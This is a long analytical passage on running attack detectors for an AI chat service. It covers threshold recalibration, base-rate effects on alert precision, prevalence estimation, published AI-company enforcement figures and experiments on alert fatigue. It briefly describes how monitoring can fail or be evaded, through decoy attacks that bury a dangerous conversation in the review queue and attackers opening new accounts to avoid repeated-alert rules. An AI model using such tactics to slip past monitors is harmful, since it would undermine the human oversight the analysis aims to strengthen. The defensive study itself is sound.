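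Some methods adjust the threshold continuously to keep up with such changes. One of them, adaptive conformal inference, which the same paper uses for comparison, needs the correct label after every prediction. The imaginary service can label at most 300 of its 100,000 daily conversations, all of which raised alerts. Its reviewers would see every false alarm but almost none of the misses, so adjusting the threshold based on their labels alone would tend to push it up.

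### How and when to recalibrate

A service can recalibrate on its own traffic without labelling much of it, because only the highest benign scores determine the threshold. Suppose it draws 10,000 recent conversations at random, ranks each by its highest score and wants a false positive rate of 0.2%. Under the conformal rule, the threshold is the 20th-highest benign score, and only conversations above it raise an alert. Reviewers start at the top and read until they have found 20 benign conversations. If they also find eight attacks, they read 28 conversations, which takes under four hours at eight minutes each. Two people can read each one independently, which is worthwhile when so few labels determine the threshold. Attacks further down the ranking barely affect it.

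This method needs no keyword filter, but reviewers must have permission to read conversations that raised no alert. Under a privacy rule like Microsoft's, they could confirm that the threshold should go up but not check how far it could safely come down.

If long conversations produce most of the false alarms, the service can repeat the procedure separately for each range of lengths, as Sheta and colleagues recommend. Each range then needs a sample large enough for its own limit.

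The service should test the new threshold on later conversations than the ones it used to set it, for example by setting it on one week's traffic and testing it on the next week's. If the service instead splits a single week's traffic at random, the two halves differ only by chance, and the test can't reveal any change over time. The service should also measure recall on several families of attack, including at least one that it didn't use to train the detector.

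Some changes require recalibrating the threshold before they take effect. An update to the detector can alter every score. A new version of the underlying model can too, either through its replies or, with a detector like GradSafe, through its internal signals. The service can run the new version on a copy of current traffic without sending alerts, and set the threshold from those scores. A new group of customers also requires recalibration, as soon as it has produced enough conversations.

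Operators can watch the daily number of false alerts between planned recalibrations. If they expect 200, chance alone would keep the number between about 170 and 230 on most days, although real traffic also varies with weekdays and holidays. A lasting rise above that range suggests that the users have changed. Attacks that score below the threshold trigger no alerts, so the service also needs to test the detector on each newly discovered attack method.

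## When attacks are rare, most alerts are false

A service can set its threshold on its own recent traffic, test it carefully and still send its reviewers mostly harmless conversations. The number of false alarms depends on the number of harmless conversations, and a busy service may have thousands of harmless conversations for every attack.

### Precision from Bayes' rule

Let *r* be the recall, *f* the false positive rate and π the base rate. Out of *N* conversations, π*N* are attacks, and *r*π*N* of those raise an alert. The other (1 − π)*N* are benign, and *f*(1 − π)*N* of those also raise an alert. Precision is the number of true alerts divided by the number of all alerts, so *N* cancels:

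precision = *r*π / (*r*π + *f*(1 − π)).

This is Bayes' rule applied to alerts. Dividing true alerts by false ones gives a form that is easier to work out in one's head:

true alerts / false alerts = (*r* / *f*) × π / (1 − π).

The ratio *r* / *f* depends on the detector and its threshold, while π / (1 − π) depends only on the traffic. A detector with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% has an *r* / *f* of 90. If one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, there are 999 benign conversations for each attack, so it produces about 11 false alerts for each true one.

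People tend to judge an alarm by how accurate the detector is and overlook how often attacks occur, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) illustrates it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. The disease affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, the test finds 99 of the 100 who are sick but also gives a positive result to 9,999 healthy people. Someone who tests positive therefore has about a 1% chance of being sick.

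### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Stefan Axelsson, a computer scientist then at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, applied this reasoning to software that searches computer logs for signs of break-ins.

1. A small network, with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users, produces about 1,000,000 log records a day.
2. It experiences one or two attempted break-ins a day.
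3. An average break-in affects about ten records, an estimate he took from an earlier study of the traces that break-ins leave.
4. One security officer, who probably has other duties, responds to the alarms.
5. An officer who finds that about half of the alarms are false will soon stop taking them seriously.

Treating every ten records as one event gives 100,000 events a day. If two of them are break-ins, the base rate is 1 in 50,000. If the detector catches every break-in and raises a false alarm on one benign event in 100,000, the officer gets about two true alarms and one false alarm a day, a precision of about two-thirds. With a more realistic recall of 70%, precision falls to 58%. If the false positive rate is one in 1,000, there are 100 false alarms a day, and precision is about 2% even with perfect recall. Axelsson concluded that a useful detector needs a false positive rate of around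 one in 100,000, and that its usefulness is limited more by this requirement than by how well it recognises break-ins.

The arithmetic is sound, and readers can replace the first three premises with figures for their own network. But the requirement of one in 100,000 depends heavily on the premise about the officer's trust. Someone willing to work through 102 alarms to find two break-ins could use a detector with a hundred times as many false alarms. Axelsson had no experiments on security staff to support that premise. In the journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), he drew on research about operators in power stations, factories and large ships. He thought this research suggested that most people would lose faith in an alarm system before half of its alarms were false.

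The journal version also compares the requirement with published tests of real detectors, using the most favourable figure where a test gave a range. Several detectors had false positive rates between ten and 1,000 times too high, so only between one alarm in ten and one in 1,000 would be real. Three others came close to the requirement. Axelsson suspected that at least one of the tests was too easy, because its benign traffic had not changed between training and testing. In 1999 he doubted that even detectors with fixed rules could reach a false positive rate of one in 100,000, but in 2000 he called the evidence on them less clear.

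He also acknowledged that counting ten records as an event was a simplification. The same issue arises with conversations, because recall, the false positive rate and the base rate must all be measured in the same unit. Suppose 100 of the imaginary service's 100,000 daily conversations are attacks, every conversation has 20 turns, and each attack has five harmful turns. The base rate is then 1 in 1,000 by conversation but 1 in 4,000 by turn.

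### A published detector in ordinary traffic

Corll's peak-plus-accumulation score had a recall of 90.8% and a false positive rate of 1.20%. Its precision was 81.5% on a test set where 5.5% of conversations were attacks. The table applies the same two rates to the imaginary service's 100,000 conversations a day.

| Base rate | Attacks a day | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
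| 5.5%, as in the test | 5,519 | 5,011 | 1,134 | 81.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 908 | 1,188 | 43% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 91 | 1,199 | 7.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 9 | 1,200 | 0.75% |

At 1 attack in 1,000, the service gets about 1,290 alerts a day, 91 of them real. Reading every alert would take 22 reviewers. The service employs five, who can read 300 alerts a day. If they pick those at random, they will see about 21% of all attacks, even though the detector catches 91%.

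Better recall would hardly improve precision. If the detector caught every attack, precision would rise from 7.0% to 7.7%. Halving the false positive rate instead would raise it to 13%.

For half the alerts to be real, true and false alerts must be equal in number, which requires

*f* = *r*π / (1 − π).

For half of the alerts to be real at a recall of 90.8%, the false positive rate would have to be 0.09% if 1 conversation in 1,000 is an attack, and 0.009% if 1 in 10,000 is. The lower rate means one false alarm in about 11,000 benign conversations, and the rate Corll measured is more than 130 times as high.

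Corll nevertheless claims that the test precision shows the patterns are "specific enough for production use". The preprint contrasts this result with what a small test would suggest, arguing that base-rate effects dominate in small tests. But those effects depend on the share of attacks in a test, not on its size. Adding 90,000 benign conversations with the same false positive rate would have made the test almost ten times as large and lowered precision to 31%, with no change to the detector. The 81.5% precision mainly reflects the decision to combine 588 attacks with 10,066 benign conversations.

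The false positive rate is better evidence of how a detector will perform in production, but the test was too small to show that a detector meets the stricter requirement. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below 0.009% would take about 33,000 benign conversations with no false alarms, more than three times as many as the test contained.

A company could still use the score to block messages automatically. This would interrupt about 1,200 harmless conversations a day on the imaginary service, which some companies might accept if users could rephrase. But if the score were used to alert five reviewers, it would need either a much lower false positive rate or a further check that removed most of the false alerts first.

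Comparing precision across papers can also be misleading. Hu and colleagues' detector had a precision of 95.9%, well above Corll's, but attacks made up 41.7% of its test set. At 1 attack in 1,000, its recall of 92.1% and false positive rate of 2.8% give a precision of only 3.2%, less than half of Corll's 7.0%. The reported precisions therefore can't establish which detector is better. The recalculated ones can't either, because the two tests used different attacks and different benign conversations.

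Conversations that raise no alert can give false reassurance for the same reason. With Corll's rates and 1 attack in 1,000 conversations, about 99.99% of those without an alert are benign. But that figure would still be 99.9% if the detector never raised an alert.

### Estimating the base rate

The simplest way for a service to estimate its base rate is to have people read a random sample of conversations, including those that raised no alert. At 1 attack in 1,000, a sample of 10,000 contains ten attacks on average and would take all five reviewers 33 days to read. If they found exactly ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 2,100 to 1 in 540. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, the sample would have a 37% chance of containing no attacks.

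Reviewers find more attacks for the same effort if high-scoring conversations are more likely to be sampled. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest samples this way to estimate the share of views that go to content that breaks a given policy. An item's chance of selection rises with its views and its risk score, and a small constant ensures that even items with very low scores can be chosen.

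Such a sample contains too many risky items, so each item must count in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. For conversations that all count equally, the estimate is

π̂ = Σ (*y*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ) / Σ (1 / *p*ᵢ),

where *y*ᵢ is 1 for an attack and 0 for a benign conversation, and *p*ᵢ is the probability of drawing that conversation. At Pinterest, using the risk score produced 6 to 11 times as many violations per sample as selecting by views alone. In a simulation, it made the confidence interval about 46% narrower. Giving the score too much influence had the opposite effect. When Dobi and colleagues raised the score to the fourth power, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score.

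Weighted sampling is much better at measuring the attacks that the detector recognises than the ones it misses. Suppose the imaginary service separates the day's 2,000 highest-scoring conversations from the other 98,000, and its reviewers read 1,000 from each group. They find 40 attacks in the high-scoring sample, which represent 80 attacks in that group. If they find just one in the other sample, it represents 98 attacks and raises the total estimate from 80 to 178. If they find none there, the rule of three still allows for up to about 294 attacks in the low-scoring group.

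Labelling mistakes also matter more when attacks are rare. Dobi and colleagues have a language model label the samples and calculate how its errors affect the estimate. If 0.1% of the items are violations and the model wrongly marks 0.1% of the rest, about half of the items it marks are harmless. Human reviewers can make the same mistake, so a second reviewer should check every sampled conversation that the first marks as an attack.

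When the labeller's error rates are known, the service can correct for them. If *m* is the share of conversations that the labeller marks as attacks, then

*m* = *r*π + *f*(1 − π).

Solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists introduced in 1978 for screening tests and which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language models that grade other models' answers:

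π = (*m* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

Corrections of this kind can be large. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) used a language model to search 2,977 UK police incident logs for signs of vulnerability. The model found some evidence of substance misuse in 12.8% of them. After the researchers used human reviews to simulate the effect of the model's errors, the estimate fell to 5.0% (95% interval 3.7% to 6.5%).

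The correction becomes unreliable when the false positive rate is much higher than the base rate. Suppose Corll's detector flags 1.29% of the imaginary service's conversations. With a recall of 90.8% and a false positive rate of 1.20%, the formula gives a base rate of 0.1%. But the 1.20% comes from 121 false alarms in 10,066 conversations, which is compatible with a true rate from about 1.0% to 1.4%. At 1.0%, the estimated base rate more than triples, to 0.32%. The estimate is negative at any false positive rate above 1.29%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the formula to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers make similar comments, replaces negative results with zero. If a service did the same, an estimate of zero would not show that it has no attacks.

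*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with AI agents that carry out transactions, in which an automated judge flagged nothing. No correction can recover the true number of problems from zero flags. For a judge that flags one case in ten, the researchers calculate a true rate of 29% to 56%. They warn that this is only a rough illustration, because their recall figure counts types of problem, while the formula needs recall for individual turns.

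The labeller's error rates also have to be measured on the kind of conversations it labels in use, because it may make more mistakes on risky content than on the examples in a convenient test set. Dobi and colleagues therefore take the items for human checking from the same weighted sample as the rest. They normally report the uncorrected figure, and apply the correction once the labeller's false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence.

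### What AI companies have published

Pinterest keeps its absolute rates for sensitive policies confidential. AI companies have released some figures on users in distress, flagged traffic or banned accounts, but the share of conversations that are attacks is missing, and these figures can't replace it.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for three kinds of distress or dependence.

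| What the user's messages may indicate | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

These users are not attackers, but the figures show how much a rate depends on what it counts. For psychosis and mania, the share of users is seven times the share of messages. For suicide, the definitions explain part of the difference, since the user figure covers explicit signs of planning or intent and the message figure also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. OpenAI warns that the estimates may change significantly as its methods improve. Like Axelsson, it compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

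*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives a figure that comes closer to measuring attacks. Its detection system flagged 0.05% of production traffic in a trial, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. An unknown share of those alerts were false, so the figure is not a rate of misuse. But the false positive rate can't be much above 0.05%, and if the system catches 90% of the attacks it is designed to find, those attacks make up at most about 1/1,800 of the traffic.

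This is encouraging evidence that false positive rates far below Corll's are achievable. A rate of 0.05% would give at least 50% precision at 1 attack in 1,000 if recall were above about 50%. At 1 attack in 10,000, the same rate would give a precision of only about 15%, even with 90% recall. The actual false positive rate could be lower, but someone would have to read the flagged traffic to find out.

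Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) reports that the company banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025. The figure rose to 1.45 million in the second half and to 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, as the 2026 edition reports. The eightfold increase in the last six months may reflect more users, better detection of violations or stricter enforcement, so it doesn't show that misuse increased eightfold. The 2025 edition mentions only the usage policy as grounds for enforcement, while the later ones also mention the terms of service and the policy on which countries Anthropic supports. None of the pages gives the total number of accounts, so readers can't calculate a ban rate from them.

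Appeals don't measure false alarms either. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, which is about 11% of appeals but only 0.4% of bans. The true share of mistaken bans could be higher or lower than 11%. Some wrongly banned users won't have appealed, and people who appealed were probably more likely than other banned users to have a good case.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes selected cases of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026. These cases show what attackers do, but not what share of conversations are attacks, because a selection of cases doesn't include a count of all conversations.

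Mishra and colleagues searched WildChat and found an escalating attack in about 1 in 3,400 conversations, which is the nearest public figure to a base rate for multi-turn attacks. That figure covers one type of attack on one free chatbot, and the search may have missed some. The rates used here, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, are plausible assumptions on either side of it, but a service would need to measure its own rate.

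### When the calculation overstates the problem

The most serious objection to this calculation is that it treats each conversation separately. Attackers may hold several conversations from the same account, so a service could wait for repeated alerts before sending an account to a reviewer. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses similar rules for computer networks, where hackers are a small share of users. Acting on every signal is expensive, and ignoring them all makes the detector useless, so the paper proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding when to respond.

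Suppose the imaginary service's 100,000 conversations come from 10,000 accounts with ten conversations each, and ten of those accounts produce all 100 attacks. The service uses Corll's detector and reviews only accounts with at least three alerts. All ten attackers will almost certainly reach three. If false alarms are independent, only about two benign accounts (0.02%) will too, so precision rises from 7% to about 83%.

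The improvement disappears if false alarms also cluster by account. Many of Corll's false alarms came from role-play, and someone who enjoys role-play may do it in every conversation. If 120 such users caused all of the roughly 1,200 false alarms, the service would review 130 accounts to find the ten attackers, a precision of 8%. The reviewers would still have far less to read than with 1,290 separate alerts, unless they had to open every conversation in an account. But waiting for a third alert gives attackers time to succeed, and an attacker who opens a new account for each conversation never reaches it. Whether clustering solves the problem depends on how alerts are distributed among real accounts, which a test on separate conversations can't measure.

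Attack rates vary, and precision varies with them. During a campaign with ten times the usual number of attacks, the imaginary service would have 1,000 a day, and precision would rise from 7% to 43%. Half of the alerts would be real if attacks reached 1.3% of conversations, or about 1,300 a day. Precision measured in a quiet month is a poor estimate of precision in a busy week. But reviewers form their expectations on ordinary days, when most alerts are still false.

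Attackers can also exploit those expectations. Axelsson mentions old security lore that intruders should get past an alarm during working hours, when staff are used to false alarms. On a chat service, an attacker could send many crude attacks as decoys. Reviewers would correctly mark them as real, so precision would rise while the more dangerous conversation waited in the queue.

Some alerts that count as false may also deserve attention. Dobi and colleagues report that their labeller's false positives are rarely harmless and usually come close to breaking the policy. If a chat service's labels include only successful attacks, a failed attempt may count as benign. At a base rate of 1 attack in 1,000, if a tenth of the 1,199 false alerts were failed attempts, counting them as real would raise precision from 7% to 16%. Precision would reach 50% only if nearly half were failed attempts, and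 the false alarms Corll describes give little reason to expect that many. A service that counts attempts as attacks must also count the ones that raised no alert, which changes its recall and its base rate.

Benign triggers, in which harmless activity matches the detector's rule, weaken the conclusion less. If a rule flags any discussion of bypassing a payroll system's approval checks, an auditor's question about bypassing them is a correct match. The alert may count as correct when judging the detector, but a reviewer still spends eight minutes on it without finding an attack.

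## What false alarms do to people in experiments

Experiments can test Axelsson's premise that a security officer will stop taking alarms seriously once about half of them are false. Researchers have given people streams of alarms, emails or network records and varied how many were real. False alarms usually slowed people down or made them respond less often. But in some experiments they made little difference, and in at least one, people kept responding to warnings they should have ignored.

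### Four mechanisms behind alert fatigue

Alert fatigue occurs when people pay less attention to alerts, or respond to them less, after receiving many of them, especially false ones. At least four mechanisms can produce it, and each leads to a distinct prediction.

| Mechanism | What happens | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Overload | More alerts arrive than people have time to read | Performance recovers when people get more time per alert, even if just as many alerts are false |
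| Loss of trust ("cry wolf") | People come to expect false alarms and stop acting on alerts | Response changes as soon as people learn how reliable the detector is, before they see any of its alerts |
| Habituation | A repeated signal gets a weaker and weaker reaction | Response weakens even if every alert is real, and recovers when the alert looks or sounds different |
| Low-prevalence effect | People overlook rare targets among the items they examine | People who open every alert and have plenty of time still dismiss more of the real ones |

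A service needs different remedies for overload and for distrust of alerts. Hiring more reviewers would relieve overload, but it would not restore a reviewer's trust in the alerts.

Loss of trust and the low-prevalence effect are especially hard to separate. If 86% of alerts are false, 14% are real, so an experiment that raises the share of false alarms also makes real attacks rarer among the alerts. To tell the two effects apart, researchers have to look at how people miss the attacks. A reviewer who has lost trust leaves the alert unopened or barely looks at it, while a reviewer influenced by low prevalence reads the conversation but wrongly calls it harmless.

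### Fifty intrusion alarms

The experiment closest to the reviewers' job is *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), which uses "false alarm rate" to mean the false alarm share. Fifty-two volunteers at the University of North Carolina Wilmington played junior analysts who had to refer each simulated security alarm to a senior colleague or dismiss it. *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance* (Roden, 2019), the master's thesis behind the experiment, reports that 41 volunteers came from two courses, one on web development and one on information security, and that two were family members.

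All the alarms were for "impossible travel", meaning logins to one account from two cities too close together in time for anyone to have travelled between them. In *Cry Wolf*, Roden and Layman (2020) modelled the alarms on real ones at the university. In one true alarm, the logins came from Seattle and Moscow less than two hours apart, both through ordinary internet providers. In one false alarm, they came from a phone in Miami and a computer in London. The user was in London, and the phone had connected through its home network. The false alarms were mostly benign triggers.

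Participants practised on five alarms and then judged 50, plus two attention checks. They could consult a playbook with typical travel times and advice, including a warning that few, many or all of the alarms might be false. One group saw 25 real alarms and 25 false ones, while the other saw 7 real and 43 false (86% false). Nobody told the participants how reliable the detector was or whether their answers were right. The researchers excluded one person who failed an attention check, which left 25 people in the 50% group and 26 in the 86% group.

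| | 50% of alarms false | 86% of alarms false |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real alarms referred, mean | 78% | 69% |
| Share of real alarms referred, median | 83% | 86% |
| Share of referrals that were correct, median | 80% | 33% |
| Time to judge all the alarms, median | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |
| Share of all alarms judged correctly, mean | 75% | 76% |

The drop in precision from 80% to 33% was statistically significant. The researchers conclude that a detector with only 50% false alarms would make analysts substantially more accurate, but the two groups judged almost the same share of alarms correctly. The precision of referrals depends on the mix of alarms as well as on the analyst, just as the precision of alerts depends on the base rate.

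A rough calculation from the published averages shows that the change in the mix of real and false alarms is enough to account for the fall in precision to 33%. The 50% group referred 78% of its real alarms and judged 75% of all its alarms correctly. Since half its alarms were false, it must have dismissed about 72% of the false ones and referred the other 28%. By the same calculation, the 86% group referred about 23% of its false alarms, so it was slightly better at dismissing them. If the 50% group had judged the other group's alarms as it judged its own, it would have referred 5.5 real alarms and 12 false ones, a precision of 31%. Roden's thesis also reports that the share of false alarms seemed not to affect how well people recognised them.

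Senior analysts would still notice the difference, because two-thirds of the cases that reached them would be false alarms. But the experiment doesn't show that false alarms made the junior analysts' judgement worse.

People in the 86% group took an average of 21.4 seconds per alarm, compared with 15.6 seconds in the 50% group, a difference that was also statistically significant. They may have checked more carefully because they trusted the detector less, or because they had seen too few real alarms to learn what one looked like. The mix of real and false alarms could also explain the difference, if false alarms take longer to judge. If both groups spent 7.5 seconds on each real alarm and 23.7 seconds on each false one, their averages would match those observed. Ruling out a VPN or a travelling phone probably takes longer than spotting a clear case, although a threefold difference is large.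 The researchers acknowledge that they still need to compare the times for real and false alarms.

The share of real alarms referred did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.098). This is weak evidence that false alarms do no harm, because each person in the 86% group saw only seven real alarms, so one mistake changed their score by 14 percentage points. The two groups also saw different sets of alarms, and some alarms were much harder than others. In the 86% group, Roden and Layman found that the share of people who judged an alarm correctly ranged from 16% to 100%.

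The reports of this result also disagree. According to the thesis, 96% of the second group's alarms were false, and that group caught nearly all the real ones, compared with about 90% in the first group. The later paper gives lower detection rates for both groups, with the second group's mean below the first's. In that paper, 43 of the second group's 50 alarms were false, which is 86%.

Participants had to decide on every alarm and had no time limit, so the experiment couldn't detect overload or show whether people would leave alarms unopened. The two groups did not differ significantly in how demanding or frustrating they found the task, and they were equally confident in their decisions. Both worked faster as the session went on, possibly because they were learning or getting tired.

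### Ignoring alarms

People are more likely to ignore alarms when they have something else to do. Frequent false alarms and rare real events also impair performance, according to Roden and Layman, who cite, among other evidence, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz's book *Cry Wolf: The Psychology of False Alarms* (1984).

*Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) describes an experiment in which 138 undergraduates worked on a demanding task that required coordination while aircraft cockpit alarms sounded and coloured warnings appeared. Either 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, which is called probability matching. The other 10% responded to all alarms or to none.

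The response rate therefore fell gradually as alarms became less reliable, which doesn't support Axelsson's idea that 50% is a special limit. It would still be a serious problem for a security team if half of its alarms went unanswered.

Probability matching is a poor strategy when people can't tell which alarms are true. If a quarter are true, someone who ignores every alarm makes the right decision 75% of the time, while someone who matches by responding to a random quarter is right only 62.5% of the time (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75). If missing a true alarm is ten times as bad as responding to a false one, the best strategy is to respond to everything. Per 100 alarms, this does as much harm as responding to 75 false alarms, compared with 250 for ignoring everything and about 206 for matching.

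At 1 attack in 1,000 conversations, 7% of the alerts from Corll's detector would be true. A reviewer who opened alerts at that same rate would open about one in 14. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, because the students' alarms were true at least 25% of the time, and reading alerts is the reviewers' main task but was not the students'.

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* also reviews later experiments in which researchers told people that an alarm system was correct 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. People then followed its alarms at a rate close to the one they were told. This fits the prediction for loss of trust, since a statement about reliability was enough to affect how people responded. A service could try this by telling reviewers when a new threshold has raised precision.

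According to the same review, people who know that a system is unreliable check its alarms more often when they can. When they can't check, they tend to follow every alarm or ignore every alarm, although only about a tenth of the students in the 1995 experiment did so. A chat reviewer can always check by reading the conversation, so distrust may slow reviewers down before it makes them miss attacks.

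In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) varied the precision of a warning and measured how quickly people responded. Later researchers cite the experiment as evidence that people respond more slowly to unreliable warnings, and they attribute the delay to time spent verifying them. In a cockpit or a power station, a slower response may be almost as bad as none. At a chat service, the extra seconds matter less for any one alert, but they reduce the number of alerts a reviewer can read in a day.

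Some people respond too much to warnings. Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, compared valid warnings with invalid ones. Participants adjusted only partly to the difference and kept responding to the invalid warnings until the end of the experiment. They found these warnings hardest to ignore when the display combined them with the information they were judging. If the same happens when people review conversations, showing them a high score beside the transcript might lead them to see attacks that aren't there.

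The kind of false alarm may matter as well. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, use "false alarm" only for collision warnings that go off at random, without any threat. A driver learns only that the system makes mistakes from such a warning. When a chat monitor flags an auditor's question about bypassing approval checks, the reviewer can see why. That might preserve some trust in the detector, but we can't tell from Bliss and colleagues' results, which give only the share of alarms that were true.

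### Compliance and reliance

People can depend on an alarm system in two ways. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, defines compliance as the tendency to act when an alert appears, and reliance as the tendency not to act while there is no alert. A chat reviewer complies by treating an alert as a probable attack, and relies on the detector by assuming that conversations without an alert are harmless.

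In principle, compliance should depend only on how many alerts are true, and reliance only on how many dangers the detector misses. If a detector raises many false alarms but never misses an attack, operators should show low compliance and complete reliance.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people behave this way. They paid 32 undergraduates to do two tasks at once. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting target under control. They also watched a gauge, which was deliberately hard to read, and were supposed to press a key when its value left a safe range. After 20 practice trials they did 80 trials of 30 seconds each, and the gauge left its range in half of them.

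One group had no alarm, and a second had an alarm that was always right. The third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also went off in 32 of the 40 trials without one. Its false positive rate was therefore 80%, but only 44% of its alarms were false, because half of the trials contained a failure. The fourth group's alarm never went off falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both imperfect alarms were correct in 60% of trials. The researchers told the students in advance which kind of error to expect, and a green or red screen after each trial showed whether their response had been correct.

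False alarms slowed the students' responses. When the alarm correctly signalled a failure, students with the false-alarm system took an average of 1.69 seconds to respond, compared with 0.41 seconds for those with the perfect alarm and 0.37 seconds for those whose system missed some failures but never raised a false alarm. Even students with no alarm responded faster than those with the false-alarm system, averaging 0.91 seconds on the corresponding trials.

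Yet the students rarely ignored a real failure. They agreed with 93% of the true alarms and 35% of the false ones. If they had been matching probabilities without checking, they would have responded to both kinds at the same rate, about 56%. They could read the gauge, and the delay suggests they did so before responding. But they were worse than students without an alarm at telling failures from safe readings.

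The false alarms reduced reliance too. This system never missed a failure, so when it was silent the students could safely have ignored the gauge and concentrated on the joystick. But their tracking got worse even in trials with no alarm and no failure, which implies that they kept looking at the gauge. An earlier simulated-drone experiment that recorded eye movements also found that frequent false alarms drew people's gaze towards the instruments.

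Dixon and colleagues offer three possible explanations. The frequent alarms may have disrupted the joystick task. False alarms may also be so noticeable that people distrust the system even when no alarm sounds. Or the students may have been looking at the gauge in advance so that they could judge the next alarm faster, although their responses were slower.

Reviewers at the chat service have less scope for this kind of checking. Under a privacy rule like Microsoft's, they can't open conversations that raised no alert, so doubting that the detector catches every attack would not help them find the ones it missed. If they could open those conversations, false alarms might prompt them to check more of them, which would take time but could turn up missed attacks.

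Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms do more damage than misses. This holds for how well and how quickly the students detected failures, but the difference in average error on the joystick task (243 with false alarms, 182 with misses) wasn't statistically significant. Each group had only eight students, and the researchers dropped one from the group whose alarm missed failures. The conclusion also concerns performance on the two tasks, not the consequences of errors. Students whose alarm missed failures could catch nearly all of them by watching the gauge, whereas nobody at the chat service watches the other 99,700 conversations.

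*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) reports the opposite result from an experiment on aviation alerts. A system with four false alarms for every miss improved accuracy and performance on a second task, and Wickens and Colcombe conclude that higher false alarm rates can be justified because misses have serious consequences. The two results are compatible. A moderate number of false alarms can be worth accepting to reduce misses, but an alarm that sounds in 80% of the trials where nothing is wrong probably sounds too often for the reduction in misses to be worth it.

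In their review *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Wickens and Dixon (2007) combined the results of 20 studies and estimated that an aid that is right less than about 70% of the time is worse than none. Both of Dixon and colleagues' imperfect alarms were less reliable than that, at 60%, and on average students did worse with them than without an alarm.

The 70% figure is easy to misuse because it refers to the share of all the aid's judgements that are correct, including its decisions not to alert. That share is a reasonable guide to what an operator experiences when dangers occur in half of all trials, as in Dixon and colleagues' experiment, but you can learn almost nothing about the alerts from it when attacks are rare. At 1 attack in 1,000, Corll's detector would classify 98.8% of the imaginary service's conversations correctly, far above the limit, even though 93% of its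 alerts would be false. The 70% limit therefore can't serve as a minimum for precision.

### Missing the few real attacks

*Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) found that people get worse at recognising attacks when attacks are rare. Participants did simulated office work with 300 emails. Depending on the group, 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails contained attacks, such as phishing messages or malicious attachments. According to Roden's thesis, the 30 participants worked at their own pace for about an hour. Before starting, they practised on 20 emails, half of them attacks, and had to recognise at least 80% of the attacks.

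Attacks in the 1% group were significantly more likely to succeed. People in that group were also the slowest, so haste doesn't explain why they missed more. Distrust of false alarms doesn't explain it either, because they were judging emails directly. The result is good evidence that the low-prevalence effect is a separate mechanism.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Each person in the 1% group received only three attacks, so if the groups were equal in size, the group's result is based on 30 attacks in total. Sawyer and Hancock report that accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the attack rate, which would mean that each halving of the rate lowers accuracy by the same number of percentage points. But three rates are too few to establish the shape of the curve, and the rule can't hold at very low rates because accuracy would fall below zero.

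For a reviewer who reads only alerts, the relevant rate is precision, the share of alerts that are real. Corll's detector has a precision of 7% at 1 attack in 1,000 conversations, which is between the two higher rates in the email experiment. At 1 in 10,000, its precision is 0.75%, slightly below the rate at which attacks were most likely to succeed in that experiment. In the intrusion-alarm experiment, 14% of the alarms were real, which may be one reason it found no clear drop in the share of real alarms that people caught.

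Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox", in which automation that removes most attacks makes people more likely to miss the rest. This applies to a chat service that automatically blocks the obvious attacks before reviewers see them. Alerts have the opposite effect, because attacks make up a larger share of alerts than of all conversations. A stricter threshold usually raises that share further, which could help reviewers recognise the attacks that still reach them, but they will still miss the attacks that no longer raise an alert.

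*Cyber Vigilance* (Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues, 2016) separately varied how rare targets were and how fast the work was. Twenty-four volunteers at a US Air Force laboratory spent 40 minutes watching a screen of network addresses. New entries appeared every 7.5 or 3.75 seconds, and participants had to press a key when a new address and port number matched an earlier pair. Matches appeared in 5% or 20% of updates. Six people worked under each combination.

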